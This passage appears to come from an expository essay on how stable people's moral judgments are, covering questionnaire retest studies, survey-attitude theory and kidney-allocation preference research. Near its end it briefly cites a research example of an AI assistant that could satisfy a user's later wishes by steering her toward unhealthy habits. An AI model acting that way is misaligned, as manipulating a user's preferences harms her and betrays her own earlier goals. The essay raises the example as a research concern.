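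| Foundation | Graham and colleagues | Curry and colleagues | Expected for students with half the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .71 | .51 | .55 |
| Fairness | .68 | .46 | .52 |
| Loyalty | .69 | .62 | .53 |
| Authority | .71 | .59 | .55 |
| Purity | .82 | .75 | .69 |

The expected figures come from the Spearman-Brown formula, which for a test of half the length reduces to r / (2 − r). Rehren lists the figures from Curry and colleagues as results for the judgment items alone, which would mean three items per foundation. Rehren lists the student figures the same way, but they probably refer to the full six-item scores. If so, test length alone could account for the average gap, because the students' correlations average .72, which the formula reduces to .57, close to the adults' average of .59.

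If both sets do refer to the same items, we need another explanation. Chance is unlikely to explain the differences for care and fairness, which are about two and a half times their standard error. The students had a mean age of 20 and the other sample a mean age of 53. The students' scores were more stable, although one might expect young people to change their minds more. Perhaps the students differed more from one another, which would raise the correlation even with the same amount of error.

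Purity has the highest correlation in both samples. This makes sense if people disagree about purity more than about care, which almost everybody endorses. Purity scores also correlate with religious attendance, and few people take up or abandon a religion within a month.

Carelessness is a less convincing explanation, because the same 137 adults gave steadier answers to a rival questionnaire. Curry and colleagues designed it to test their theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do, to identify seven such problems, each corresponding to a moral domain: family, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property. The theory has no separate domain for care or purity. Curry and colleagues regard harm as wrong when it breaks the terms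 of cooperation, and disgusting behaviour as a moral matter only when it affects others.

The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire has 42 items, chosen from 154 using the answers of 1,392 British adults. Like the MFQ, it has a relevance half and a judgment half, with three items per domain in each. One judgment item is "You should always put the interests of your family first." When people answered the judgment items again after a month, the correlations between their first and second scores ranged from .66 for fairness to .87 for family.

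Each of these scores also uses three items, so the number of items can't explain why they were steadier than the MFQ scores, but the choice of items might. Curry and colleagues kept the items that best captured the core of each domain and checked how strongly each one correlated with the others in its group, while the MFQ's designers deliberately chose a broader mix. Rating three similar statements about family is almost like answering one question three times, so the errors cancel and the shared opinion remains.

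Even the higher MFQ retest correlations leave a lot of uncertainty about an individual's score. Suppose loyalty scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. At a retest correlation of .69, the typical error is 5 × √.31, or about 2.8 points. If Ruth scores 19, three points above the average moderate, she is only about one typical error above that average and might well score below it next month.

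### The same statements after a year or more

The longest intervals come from a panel of Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The political scientists Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith had a final sample of 127 people, who answered the MFQ three times, with about two and a half years between the first and second rounds and about a year between the second and third. Rehren used their published data to check the judgment statements one by one. The correlations below are averages over single statements.

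| Foundation | Retest correlation, 2.5 years / 1 year | Answers that changed, 2.5 years / 1 year | Answers that reversed, 2.5 years / 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .69 / .81 | 44% / 34% | 13% / 10% |
| Fairness | .71 / .73 | 46% / 40% | 16% / 14% |
| Loyalty | .72 / .76 | 48% / 43% | 13% / 14% |
| Authority | .68 / .81 | 49% / 38% | 17% / 11% |
| Purity | .73 / .83 | 51% / 45% | 20% / 15% |

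Purity has the highest correlations and also the largest share of changed answers, probably because people differ more about purity to begin with.

The reversal rates are close to the 14% found for dilemma ratings after a week, and Rehren treats the two kinds of judgment as about equally stable.

I would give the MFQ statements more credit than that comparison does.

The interval was about 130 times as long as in the dilemma study, and the standard MFQ has no neutral option, so every change of side counts as a reversal. People in the dilemma study could also answer "Neither", and their verdicts changed in about a quarter of cases within a week if moves to and from that option are included.

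According to Penn State, the researchers recruited several hundred people from Mechanical Turk, but only 127 of them were in the final sample. People who keep answering surveys for three and a half years may be steadier than those who drop out. On the other hand, Rehren found no sign that the researchers had screened out inattentive respondents, who would make the answers look less stable.

As with the dilemmas, many changes did not last. If someone reversed an answer between the first two rounds, the odds that they reversed it again in the third were about five times as high as for other answers. Given the overall rates, roughly a third of reversed answers must have changed back. If the reversals were only random error around a fixed opinion, half would have changed back. Few people will have been repeating an answer from memory after a year, so some of the changes were probably real.

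For every foundation except purity, these correlations are higher after two and a half years than those Curry and colleagues found after a month. Moral opinions presumably don't become more stable the longer one waits, so the difference must come from the samples or from how the researchers collected and scored the answers. The MFQ therefore has no single retest correlation that holds across studies.

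### Two items per foundation

Hatemi and Smith had earlier reached a much less favourable conclusion about the foundations. In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2016), they and three colleagues tested whether moral foundations theory explains political differences. They reasoned that if political attitudes grow out of innate moral intuitions, the foundations should be fairly stable, changes in them should lead to changes in political attitudes, and genes should account for part of the differences between people. They followed a sample of Australian twins from about 2008 to about 2010. Participants' scores changed substantially, the changes explained little about political attitudes, and there was little evidence that the scores were heritable.

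Haidt, who had reviewed an earlier version of the paper for another journal, raised the objection about short scales in *Are moral foundations heritable?* The 20-item MFQ did not exist at the time of the first round, so the researchers made their own measure with two relevance items per foundation. The MFQ's designers later dropped three of those ten items because they did not help reliability.

Haidt tested the twin study's ten items on 28,596 people who had answered an older, 40-item version of the questionnaire. Average internal consistency was .74 with six items per foundation, .71 with the short MFQ's four, and .53 with the twin study's two. The average correlation with political ideology, ignoring its direction, fell from .45 with six items per foundation to .40 with four and .29 with two.

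The twin researchers had defended their short measure by showing that it correlated at .73 to .88 with the four-item scores. Haidt pointed out that the short scores were part of the longer ones. When he generated four columns of random digits, the average of two columns correlated at .74 with the average of all four. This is a strong reply, because items that measured nothing would have produced correlations almost as high.

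The researchers also reported respectable internal consistencies for their two-item scores. Haidt attributed this to some people rating every consideration as highly relevant and others rating everything lower, which makes any two relevance items tend to agree. In a nationally representative American sample, the relevance items for all five foundations together had an internal consistency of .89, against .70 for the judgment items. If the foundations are distinct, combining their relevance items shouldn't produce such a consistent scale.

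The short measure would lower the retest correlation even if people's values had not changed at all. If we take .53 as the reliability in the first round and .71 in the second, the attenuation formula puts the highest correlation we could expect at √(.53 × .71), or .61. A much lower figure could still point to real change, so Haidt goes a little too far in saying that nothing follows about stability. But the Australian data are poor evidence of instability, because the two rounds also used different questionnaires, and a low correlation might just mean that the questionnaires did not measure quite the same thing.

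This objection applies less to the finding on heritability, though that finding is still weak. In the simplest version of the twin method, heritability is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If the true correlations were .50 and .25, heritability would be .50. A measure with a reliability of .53 would lower the correlations to about .27 and .13, and the heritability estimate to about .27. With the better questionnaire used in the second round, the estimate would be about .36. Noise would therefore hide only part of a genetic influence of that size, but the rest could easily go undetected in a small sample. Haidt adds that almost every aspect of personality is heritable to some degree, which makes it more likely that the researchers measured the foundations badly than that they found a rare exception.

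### Whether politics or morals come first

In *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019), the political scientists Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith used new data to try to answer the objection that a poor instrument explained the earlier results. The data came from the Mechanical Turk panel, from more than 400 Australians and from more than a thousand participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. They found no support for the objection. In their summary for the journal's website, they report consistent evidence that political attitudes are stable, but only "some evidence" that these attitudes predict moral foundations better than the foundations predict the attitudes.

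This kind of comparison tests whether Ruth's politics in the first round help predict her morals in the second, after accounting for her earlier morals. The test is then repeated with morals and politics swapped. Haidt had warned that the comparison is unfair if either morals or politics is measured better than the other. The twin study used 23 items to measure political ideology.

An example shows how large the problem can be. Suppose that nobody's morals or politics ever change, that the two correlate at .50, and that neither influences the other. Give the moral scores a reliability of .53 and the political scores one of .90. The observed correlation between morals and politics, c, is then .50 × √(.53 × .90), or about .35, and it is the same within and between rounds. If s is the retest correlation of whatever we are trying to predict, the weight of the other variable in the prediction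 is

c × (1 − s) / (1 − c²)

This calculation gives a weight of .18 for politics as a predictor of later morals and .04 for morals as a predictor of later politics. Political change therefore seems to come first, even though the calculation assumes that neither changed. This happens because the first moral score is a noisy measure of a person's values, and the political score supplies some of the information it misses. With the six-item reliability of .74, the weights are .13 and .05, so a better questionnaire reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Only a model that also correctly estimates the measurement error in both the moral and political scores would remove it.

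Haidt also disputes what the theory predicts. He argues that someone who becomes a bit more compassionate after travelling in a poor country won't necessarily change parties, because political identity depends on friends, community and the story people tell about themselves. On this view, small but real changes in moral scores could have no visible effect on politics.

The claim that moral foundations are unstable in absolute terms is hard to defend against the objection. The researchers' own Mechanical Turk data count against it, because answers to single statements had an average correlation of about .7 after two and a half years. The claim that political attitudes are more stable than MFQ scores is more plausible, but some of the difference must come from the political scales being longer and better. The hypothesis that politics shape moral answers is reasonable and has some support. If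 it is true, Ruth's loyalty score might partly reflect which party she votes for.

### Scores and generosity

Stable scores would be more interesting if they predicted what people do. Researchers in Türkiye gave the MFQ-2 and the relevance half of the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire to a sample that matched the population in age and gender, and 1,099 people remained after exclusions. The participants also played two economic games. In the dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum to share with another, which measures generosity. In the public goods game, everyone can put money into a common pool, which the organisers double and divide equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each member is tempted to keep their own money and still take a share of the pool.

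The total MFQ-2 score correlated at .06 with contributions to the pool and had no significant correlation with generosity. The care score correlated at .08 with contributions and .07 with generosity. The total score on the rival questionnaire correlated at .22 with contributions and .15 with generosity. Even the highest of these correlations explains less than 5% of the variation in contributions.

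Measurement error cannot easily explain the weak result for the MFQ-2. One decision in a game is a poor sample of anyone's conduct, so noise could hide a stronger link. But if a single decision has a reliability of .40 and the questionnaires have one of .85, correcting for both would raise a correlation of .06 only to about .11, and one of .22 to about .37.

The stakes were also very low. Fifty randomly chosen participants received 50 lira for taking part, but the researchers carried out the decisions of only two participants and their partners, with 100 lira for each of the two. It is also not very surprising that a questionnaire about cooperation predicts behaviour in a cooperation game. The MFQ-2 covers concerns such as purity and authority, which participants had no occasion to act on in either game.

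The MFQ-2 did better at predicting other answers. Across eight measures, including the two games, religiosity, political outlook and dislike of uncertainty, it explained an average of 12% of the variance, compared with 5% for the rival questionnaire. Part of this advantage may come from answering habits. When the researchers sorted participants into groups, one group scored high on all six foundations and another scored low on all of them. These groups may differ in the strength of their moral convictions, or in how readily they agree with statements. Zakharin and Bates also needed a general factor for the tendency to agree in their model of the older questionnaire. Someone who readily agrees with statements this year will probably do so next year too, which would make their scores stable whether or not they contribute money to the pool.

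## Values surveys repeated over years

In the MFQ panels, people changed their answers over several years, but it is unclear how many of them had changed their minds. Political scientists have argued about the same problem since 1964, starting from interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Converse reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* that only about 13 in 20 people took the same side of a typical policy question in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin flips. Party loyalty was far more stable.

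Converse also found that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as those in the second did. If opinions had been drifting, the more recent answers should have predicted better. In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate, Smith (1981) adds that the overall split of opinion hardly changed, so any real conversions in one direction would have had to balance those in the other almost exactly.

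Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion. In what he called the "black and white" model, one group has a firm view that never changes and everyone else answers at random. The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about whether government or private enterprise should provide housing and electric power. Converse thought fewer than 20% of voters had a firm view on that issue. For the other issues, he allowed for a small third group who had really changed their minds.

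Suppose that 30% of people have a firm view and the other 70% answer by flipping a coin. Half of the coin-flippers will take the same side twice, so 65% of all people will (30% + 35%), which matches Converse's 13 in 20. After a third interview, 47.5% will have given the same answer every time, and more than a third of those will be coin-flippers. Even three matching answers from Ruth would therefore be only modest evidence that she had an opinion.

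### Separating error from change

With three rounds, researchers can estimate error and change separately. Error weakens every correlation to the same extent, however long the gap, while lasting changes accumulate. The sociologist David Heise turned this into a method in 1969, and Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, sets out the derivation. Let R be the reliability of the question, and let s12 and s23 be the correlations between people's true scores in neighbouring rounds. The observed correlations are then

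r12 = R × s12

r23 = R × s23

r13 = R × s12 × s23

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only R:

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

true stability from first to last round = r13 / reliability

If r12 and r23 are both .60 and r13 is .55, the reliability is .36 / .55, or about .65, and the true stability is .55 / .65, or about .84. Most of the gap between .55 and 1 therefore comes from measurement error, though a researcher who saw only the .55 might think that people's values had changed a great deal.

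In Converse's pattern, all three correlations are about equal. If each is .30, the formula gives a reliability of .30 and a true stability of 1. On this reading, everybody had an opinion and kept it, but the questions measured those opinions very badly. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the same interviews with a related model and blamed nearly all the inconsistency on vague questions. He pointed out that Converse himself had revised the questions for congressmen, who had trouble answering the simplistic originals.

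The two explanations are harder to tell apart than the near-perfect fit suggests. Suppose, as Achen might, that the public is evenly divided on an issue and everyone has a fixed view, but people give the answer that matches their view only 77% of the time because the question is vague. Then 65% of people will take the same side twice and 47.5% three times, exactly as in the coin-flipping example. Under both explanations, people who switched sides between the first two interviews are equally likely to take either side in the third. Even a fourth interview would hardly help, since 39% would give the same answer all four times under Converse's explanation and 36% under Achen's.

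Other kinds of evidence support each side. Converse found that people who had brought up an issue themselves in the interview gave much steadier answers about it. Smith reports that when a 1978 survey asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7% said they didn't know when that option wasn't mentioned, and 22.4% did when it was. Some people evidently do invent answers to be polite. But the questions also affect reliability. In *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, Alwin and Krosnick estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from five panels, each surveyed three times, and found that questions with more response options tended to be more reliable. Smith suggests a continuum rather than a sharp line between having an attitude and having none, which seems right to me.

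The three-wave formula assumes that the question is equally reliable each time, which may not be true if respondents get used to it. A variant by Wiley and Wiley drops this assumption but assumes instead that the amount of error stays the same.

Both versions also work only if errors are unrelated from one round to the next. Suppose nobody's values change and the correlation between any two rounds should be .55. If people remember some of their answers from the previous round but none from the round before that, r12 and r23 might rise to .60 while r13 stays at .55. The formula would then give .65 and .84, as in the worked example, although the correct figures are .55 and 1.

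The method also assumes that people's next position depends only on their present one. Someone who becomes bitter during a divorce and later returns to their old views violates this assumption. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that even minor violations can bias the estimates badly, and that the estimates can vary a lot from sample to sample. With 150 respondents, the typical chance error in a correlation of .55 is about .06. If r13 in the worked example had been .60, the estimated true stability would be 1, and if it had been .50, the estimate would be .69. When Valera applied the method to an environmental attitude test that 30 high-school students took three times, one of the stability estimates was above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

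### Mixed feelings, sampled each time

Converse and Achen both assume that people with an opinion have a single one. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that most people have reasons on both sides of most issues and answer survey questions based on whichever reasons come to mind. Those they have thought about recently do so more easily. One teacher in their study strongly favoured more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

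On this theory, people's answers vary even when their underlying tendencies are stable. If 80% of Ruth's reasons favour one side and she answers with the first that comes to mind, any two of her answers will conflict 32% of the time (2 × .8 × .2). If she thinks of three reasons and goes with the majority, the figure falls to about 19%. People who know more about politics, and so have more reasons ready, should therefore give more consistent answers. Zaller and Feldman cite two studies that found this using tests of political knowledge, although earlier research had not.

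Only about half of Americans gave the same answer in January and June 1980 when asked about relations with Russia, and the same was true for government services. Most of those who changed their answers moved into or out of the middle position or "unsure". Only 13% switched sides on Russia and 10% on services. People reversed their ratings of trolley-type dilemmas about as often when asked again a week later.

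To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 survey that asked people twice, a month apart, for their answer and what was on their minds. Among respondents who gave their reasons after answering, those whose reasons all supported the same side across both interviews repeated their answer 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the issue. Those with evenly balanced reasons did so 50% to 59% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who have just changed their answer will naturally give reasons for the new one, and experiments have shown that people will even defend answers they never gave.

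Other respondents talked about the issue before answering, which partly avoids this problem. Their corresponding figures were 73% to 88% and 54% to 63%, a smaller difference, and at most 16 people per issue had evenly balanced reasons. Mixed reasons within a single interview also barely predicted whether someone's answer would change. Zaller and Feldman think people often don't notice their own conflicts because one way of seeing an issue keeps the other out of mind. The teacher fits that explanation well, but so would someone who chose an answer for no particular reason and then justified it. Zaller later wrote that the model remained sound but his earlier work with it had understated opinions that political elites cannot easily shape.

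Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, attribute much of the noise in survey answers to the respondents themselves. They mostly asked people to choose between two invented political candidates, then gave them a few similar choices and repeated the original one. On average across 53 surveys, 23% of respondents changed their answer within minutes. Improving the wording of four old survey questions hardly helped, as two became slightly less stable and two slightly more, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Asking the same lead-in question both times, so that the same considerations would be fresh in people's minds, also made almost no difference, which counts somewhat against Zaller and Feldman's account.

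Jenke and King told people that one candidate had a three-in-four chance of being better for them and the country, and asked them to vote in several contests. Across eight experiments of this kind, about half the respondents mixed their votes instead of always picking the candidate with the better odds. Jenke and King conclude that people choose partly at random even when they know what they prefer.

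Invented candidates are a poor test of this claim, though it may be true. The choices have no consequences, and a respondent filling four offices might reasonably spread the votes around. Choosing between two lists of attributes also requires people to weigh several things at once, as a trolley dilemma does, while a values questionnaire usually asks about one thing at a time and averages the answers. The study is better evidence that people can change their answers even when the wording is clear and no time has passed, as the students did when they answered the MFQ six times in one session.

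### Personal values over several years

Averaging makes personal values look steadier than opinions on single policies, as expected. In *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2019) gave eight scales to 864 American adults in four rounds about a year apart, with about 570 taking part in the last. The scales measured how far people put their own interests ahead of a wider community's, for example through materialism, competitiveness or a sense of duty to family.

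Retest correlations for the values ranged from .69 to .82 after one year and from .54 to .75 after three. Personality traits in the same sample were only slightly more stable, with correlations of .68 to .84 over three years. Materialism was the most stable value, at .82 after one year and .75 after three. If all the change in its scores in the first year had been lasting and had continued at the same rate, its three-year correlation would have been .82 × .82 × .82, or .55. Most of the change in a single year must therefore have been temporary or noise.

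These correlations measure only rank-order stability, which is how well people keep their positions relative to one another. Average scores also changed. On most of the scales, people became slightly less self-interested and more community-minded as they got older. The score for putting self-interest first fell by about a quarter of a point a year on a scale from 0 to 100. At that rate, it would take 52 years to fall by one standard deviation.

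Younger and older participants differed in the same direction at the start of the study, when age correlated at −.18 with putting self-interest first and at −.17 with materialism. These differences could arise because people change as they age or because they grew up in different times. Following the same people helps to separate the two explanations, but the researchers analysed change by age instead of by survey round, so the yearly figures probably also reflect some differences between generations.

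The evidence was mixed for the common idea that values settle with age. Only two of the eight scales showed rank-order stability rising steadily from people in their twenties to people in their fifties. One measured the sense of duty to family and other groups. The other was an index of "mature" values, on which people scored higher for valuing wisdom and honesty and lower for valuing wealth and social power.

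That index includes items from Schwartz's values survey, but none of its eight scales measures Schwartz's ten basic values. Thalmayer and colleagues summarise two panel studies that measured those values. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) surveyed adults in New Zealand three times, a year apart, and found little average change. Older participants gave more weight to conservation (tradition, conformity and security) and to the welfare of others, and less to openness and personal success. Vecchione and colleagues (2016) surveyed young Italian adults three times over eight years, at an age when people often leave home, start work and have children. On average, participants came to value conformity slightly more, but their values were otherwise substantially stable.

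Even a high correlation over a few years does not show whether people's values will keep changing. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) asked whether people keep updating their views or return to a settled baseline after temporary shifts. If each change becomes the starting point for the next, correlations keep falling as the interval between surveys grows, but if people return to a baseline, correlations fall at first and then level off. Answers to Converse's policy questions fit the second pattern, because they matched as well four years apart as two years apart.

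Three years are too short to tell whether the fall in the correlation for materialism from .82 to .75 reflects steady updating or temporary shifts around a baseline. With steady updating, the correlation should be about .55 after ten years, whereas with temporary shifts it might stay close to .75. A researcher would have to wait most of a decade to see a clear difference, and some respondents would drop out in that time.

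Stability also seems to depend on the issue. According to Peter Levine, Kiley and Vaisey found a mixture of stability and change, but extraordinarily few people changed their opinion about abortion. Few people seem to answer questions about it at random, as some of the respondents Converse described did. Many people have thought about abortion and regard it as a moral question, and either fact could explain why they stick to their opinions.

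### Attitudes held on moral grounds

In five studies, Luttrell and Togans found that attitudes last longer when people regard them as moral, and measured how large the effect is. In most of the studies, they asked people directly how far an attitude reflected their core moral beliefs. They measured the same attitudes again a few days to two months later. A total of 1,395 people completed both rounds.

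Most attitudes were stable, with an average correlation of .75 between the two rounds. When people saw an attitude as one standard deviation more moral than average, each point of difference between respondents in the first round predicted .85 of a point in the second. For attitudes that people saw as less moral than average, the figure was .73. The gap between the two figures is reliable but small, accounting for only about 2% of the variation in later attitudes.

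Attitudes to Donald Trump and same-sex marriage were clearly more stable among people who saw the issue as moral. The pattern was similar for affirmative action and police officers but not statistically significant, and it was reversed for coffee and recycling. The recycling result probably means little, because nearly everyone was in favour both times.

Attitudes were somewhat more likely to last when the person saw that particular topic as a moral one. The effect was not strongest for topics that most people regard as moral, and a general tendency to moralise did not explain it. If Ruth regards eating meat as a moral question and her brother regards it as a matter of taste, her attitude is somewhat more likely to last than his, even if they start with the same view.

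The longest follow-up in this research tracked 149 students for a year, and only on their attitudes to alcohol. It showed the same pattern in a weaker form. All five studies compared only two rounds at a time, so they can't distinguish more lasting attitudes from more careful answers. The results would have looked the same if nobody's attitude had changed but people had answered more carefully about issues they saw as moral, with a reliability of .85 instead of .73.

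## The same kidney patients, compared in up to ten sessions

There are fewer donated kidneys than patients who need one, and several teams have proposed training allocation software on people's views about who should come first. The teams show people pairs of invented patients, ask which one should get the kidney, and fit a formula to the choices. Each person usually answers in a single sitting, so the teams are treating that day's choices as the person's moral view.

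Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's judgments to score patients in kidney exchanges, where patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. They made up eight patients who differed in age (30 or 70), how much they drank before diagnosis, and whether they had had skin cancer. Each of 289 online workers judged all 28 possible pairs once, taking about seven minutes on average. In a simulated exchange, the software first arranged as many transplants as possible and used the scores only to break ties, but it still found a kidney for the most popular kind of patient nearly twice as often as for the least popular. Freedman and colleagues call this a proof of concept and do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange.

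Breaking ties this way turns mild preferences into firm rules. The scores imply that a randomly chosen participant has about a 60% chance of picking a 30-year-old who drank heavily over a 70-year-old who rarely drank, if neither has had cancer. But software using such scores always picks the higher-scoring patient, as *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out. Random changes of mind should mostly cancel out across 289 people, but a tool trained on Ruth's choices alone would lack that averaging.

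### How often people changed their choice

In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether one session is enough to measure a person's moral preferences. In two small studies, people compared 60 pairs of kidney patients per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs were repeated across sessions. For these, the researchers measured response stability, the share of times a person gave their own most common answer to a pair. If Ruth picks Patient A in eight sessions out of ten, her response stability for that pair is 80% and her instability is 20%.

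In Study Two, average stability was about 99% for uncontroversial pairs and 86% to 88% for controversial ones. Across both studies, instability on the controversial pairs was about 10% to 18%.

An average instability of 18% is larger than it sounds, because with two options response stability cannot fall below 50%. Someone who flips a coin in all ten sessions will usually choose one patient more often than the other, and their stability will average 62%. Pure guessing therefore produces an instability of 38%, and 18% is nearly half of that. The 18% average could mean that everybody wavers a little, or that nearly half the participants choose at random and the rest never change, much as in Converse's model of voters.

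Instability also understates how often a person's answers in two sessions conflict. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers in two sessions about 24% of the time (2 × .86 × .14). The hard kidney choices may therefore be about as changeable as verdicts on trolley-type dilemmas, although the participants didn't have to imagine killing anyone.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with a larger group. They asked people to complete five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about two days apart on average. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features so that people would not recognise the repeats. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. People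 who return for several sessions of about 22 minutes each are probably more conscientious than most, so the general public's answers might be less stable.

The patients differed in up to eight features, including the number of children who depended on them and the years of life they would gain. In one of the easiest pairs, Patient A would gain 15 years and Patient B 10, but B was better placed on the other seven features. In one of the harder pairs, the patients were identical on four features, but A had no criminal record and did not drink, while B had three children and was not obese. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20%, and was clearly lower for the two pairs with the fewest tradeoffs than for the other four. Random choices would have produced instability of 34% to 38%, depending on how many sessions a participant completed.

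### Why close comparisons change most

Researchers often describe such choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each patient a positive score p, and the chance of choosing A over B is A's share of the two scores:

P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If A's score is three times B's, people will choose A 75% of the time. To apply the model to patients nobody has compared yet, Keswani and colleagues built the scores out of the patients' features. Each feature F gets a weight β that measures how much it matters to a particular person:

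ln [P(A) / P(B)] = sum over all features of β × (A's value − B's value)

Suppose Ruth gives a weight of 0.2 to each year of life gained and 0.9 to each child a patient has, and ignores everything else. Patient A would gain 15 years and has one child, while Patient B would gain 10 years and has two. A's extra five years are worth 1.0 and B's extra child is worth 0.9, so A scores 0.1 higher. The chance that Ruth chooses A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.1), or 52%. The table also shows what happens if A would gain 25 years, and if both patients then have the same number of children.

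| Patient A compared with Patient B | A's lead | Chance of choosing A | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 more years, 1 fewer child | 0.1 | 52% | 50% |
| 15 more years, 1 fewer child | 2.1 | 89% | 19% |
| 15 more years, equal number of children | 3.0 | 95% | 9% |

Ruth's weights are the same in every row, so her values have not changed. She would still contradict herself half the time in the first row, because the years and the child almost balance and any small disturbance decides her answer.

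Keswani and colleagues measured difficulty by the size of the lead, and people's answers were less stable when the lead was small. Answers were also less stable if people considered more features, and slightly less stable if they took longer to answer. The researchers conclude that instability is not just random noise, since it is related to how people think about the choice.

The association with difficulty only weakly supports this conclusion, because random noise would produce the same association, as the table shows. The measure of difficulty also depends on the noise, because the researchers estimated each person's weights from that person's other choices. If Ruth is careless, her choices follow the features less closely and her estimated weights shrink. With weights half as large, A's lead in the second row falls from 2.1 to 1.05, and the comparison looks harder although the patients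 are the same. Careless answers may also inflate the number of features by making irrelevant ones look slightly relevant, so a distracted person may look like someone with a complicated rule. The link with response time is harder to explain this way, but it was modest.

### Changed answers and changed rules

Six repeated pairs say little about whether someone's way of choosing has changed. To measure this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate predictive model to each person's 60 answers in each session, then had the models for different sessions predict the choice in 10,000 random comparisons. Their measure of model stability corrects for agreement by chance:

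model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the models for Ruth's first and second sessions agree on 85% of comparisons, and chance alone would produce 50%, her model stability is .35 / .50, or .70. The researchers call a low value "model instability."

Two models, each fitted to 60 noisy answers, will disagree somewhat even if the person's rule is fixed. This may be why people with unstable responses also tended to have unstable models (a correlation of .65). Models from sessions further apart agreed less, which is better evidence of real change because constant noise would not have that effect. But the correlation between agreement and elapsed time was only −.12, so most people's rules cannot have changed much over a week or so.

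The researchers split the participants at the median of each measure, so about half count as unstable on each, however stable people are in general. Among the 147 who were above the median on both, the models became simpler from session to session, and the feature that mattered most to each person came to matter even more. The 49 people with stable responses but unstable models showed the same pattern, though they started with more complicated rules.

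Another 55 people had unstable responses but stable models. They used many features throughout and hardly changed how they weighted them, so they may have faced more near-ties. The remaining 153 were unstable on both measures. Their models used the most features and the weights changed a lot, which could mean that these people approached each pair afresh or answered partly at random. They also answered faster than the 55, which somewhat favours partly random answering.

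Choices alone can't show whether people had reasons for changing their answers. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people about two pairs of kidney patients that had produced many changed answers in the ten-session research. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one pair and 12 to 8 on the other. Many ignored small differences or dropped features to make the choice manageable. Four changed an opinion while talking it through. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some of these six said that more information about the patients might change their decision. So at least some people revise their views for reasons, although an interviewer who keeps asking for reasons probably prompts more revision than a survey does.

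### How well software predicts unstable people

Keswani and colleagues then trained three kinds of model to predict the 404 participants' choices. Two learned from one person's answers at a time, and the third, an early language model called GPT-2, learned from everybody's answers together. All three had higher error rates for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-2 to 16 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on one person at a time, but GPT-2 made more errors for every group.

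Part of this gap is unavoidable. If Ruth gives her usual answer to a hard pair only 86% of the time, software that always predicts that answer will still be wrong 14% of the time, so these errors don't show that it has her values wrong. More worryingly, predictions for the least stable group generally got worse the more questions people had answered since the model was trained. This happened for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and the result for the second narrowly missed statistical significance. Constant carelessness would have made predictions equally bad throughout, so some of these people's rules had probably changed, or they had become more careless.

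Instability can also interfere with collecting the answers. Some researchers use active learning, which chooses each new question based on earlier answers so that people need to answer fewer. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that this can still work if instability is fairly small and the type of formula the software uses roughly fits how the person decides.

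### Which answer should count

Suppose Ruth weighs six features in March, but by April she relies almost entirely on years of life gained. Keswani and colleagues ask whether hospital software meant to represent her should follow her March answers, her April answers, some average, or neither. They think it depends on why she changed.

The case for the later answer is that people may discover what they care about by choosing. Few people have compared kidney patients before, so Ruth may have started by considering everything on the screen and gradually realised that most of it did not matter to her. Her April answers would then express a better-formed view. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defends a related standard, under which an outcome is good to the extent that the person still endorses it, judging by their final preferences.

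The main argument for the earlier answer is that the same simplification could come from fatigue. After a few hundred comparisons, looking only at years of life gained is also the quickest way to finish. If the software should represent Ruth when she has considered all the information, her March answer is the better guide. Another argument is that outside influence may have changed the later answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) gives an example in which Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant that aims only to satisfy her later wishes might do best by encouraging the unhealthy habit, which the original Alice would have found horrifying. A kidney survey is unlikely to manipulate anyone like this, but a tool that people consult every day might.

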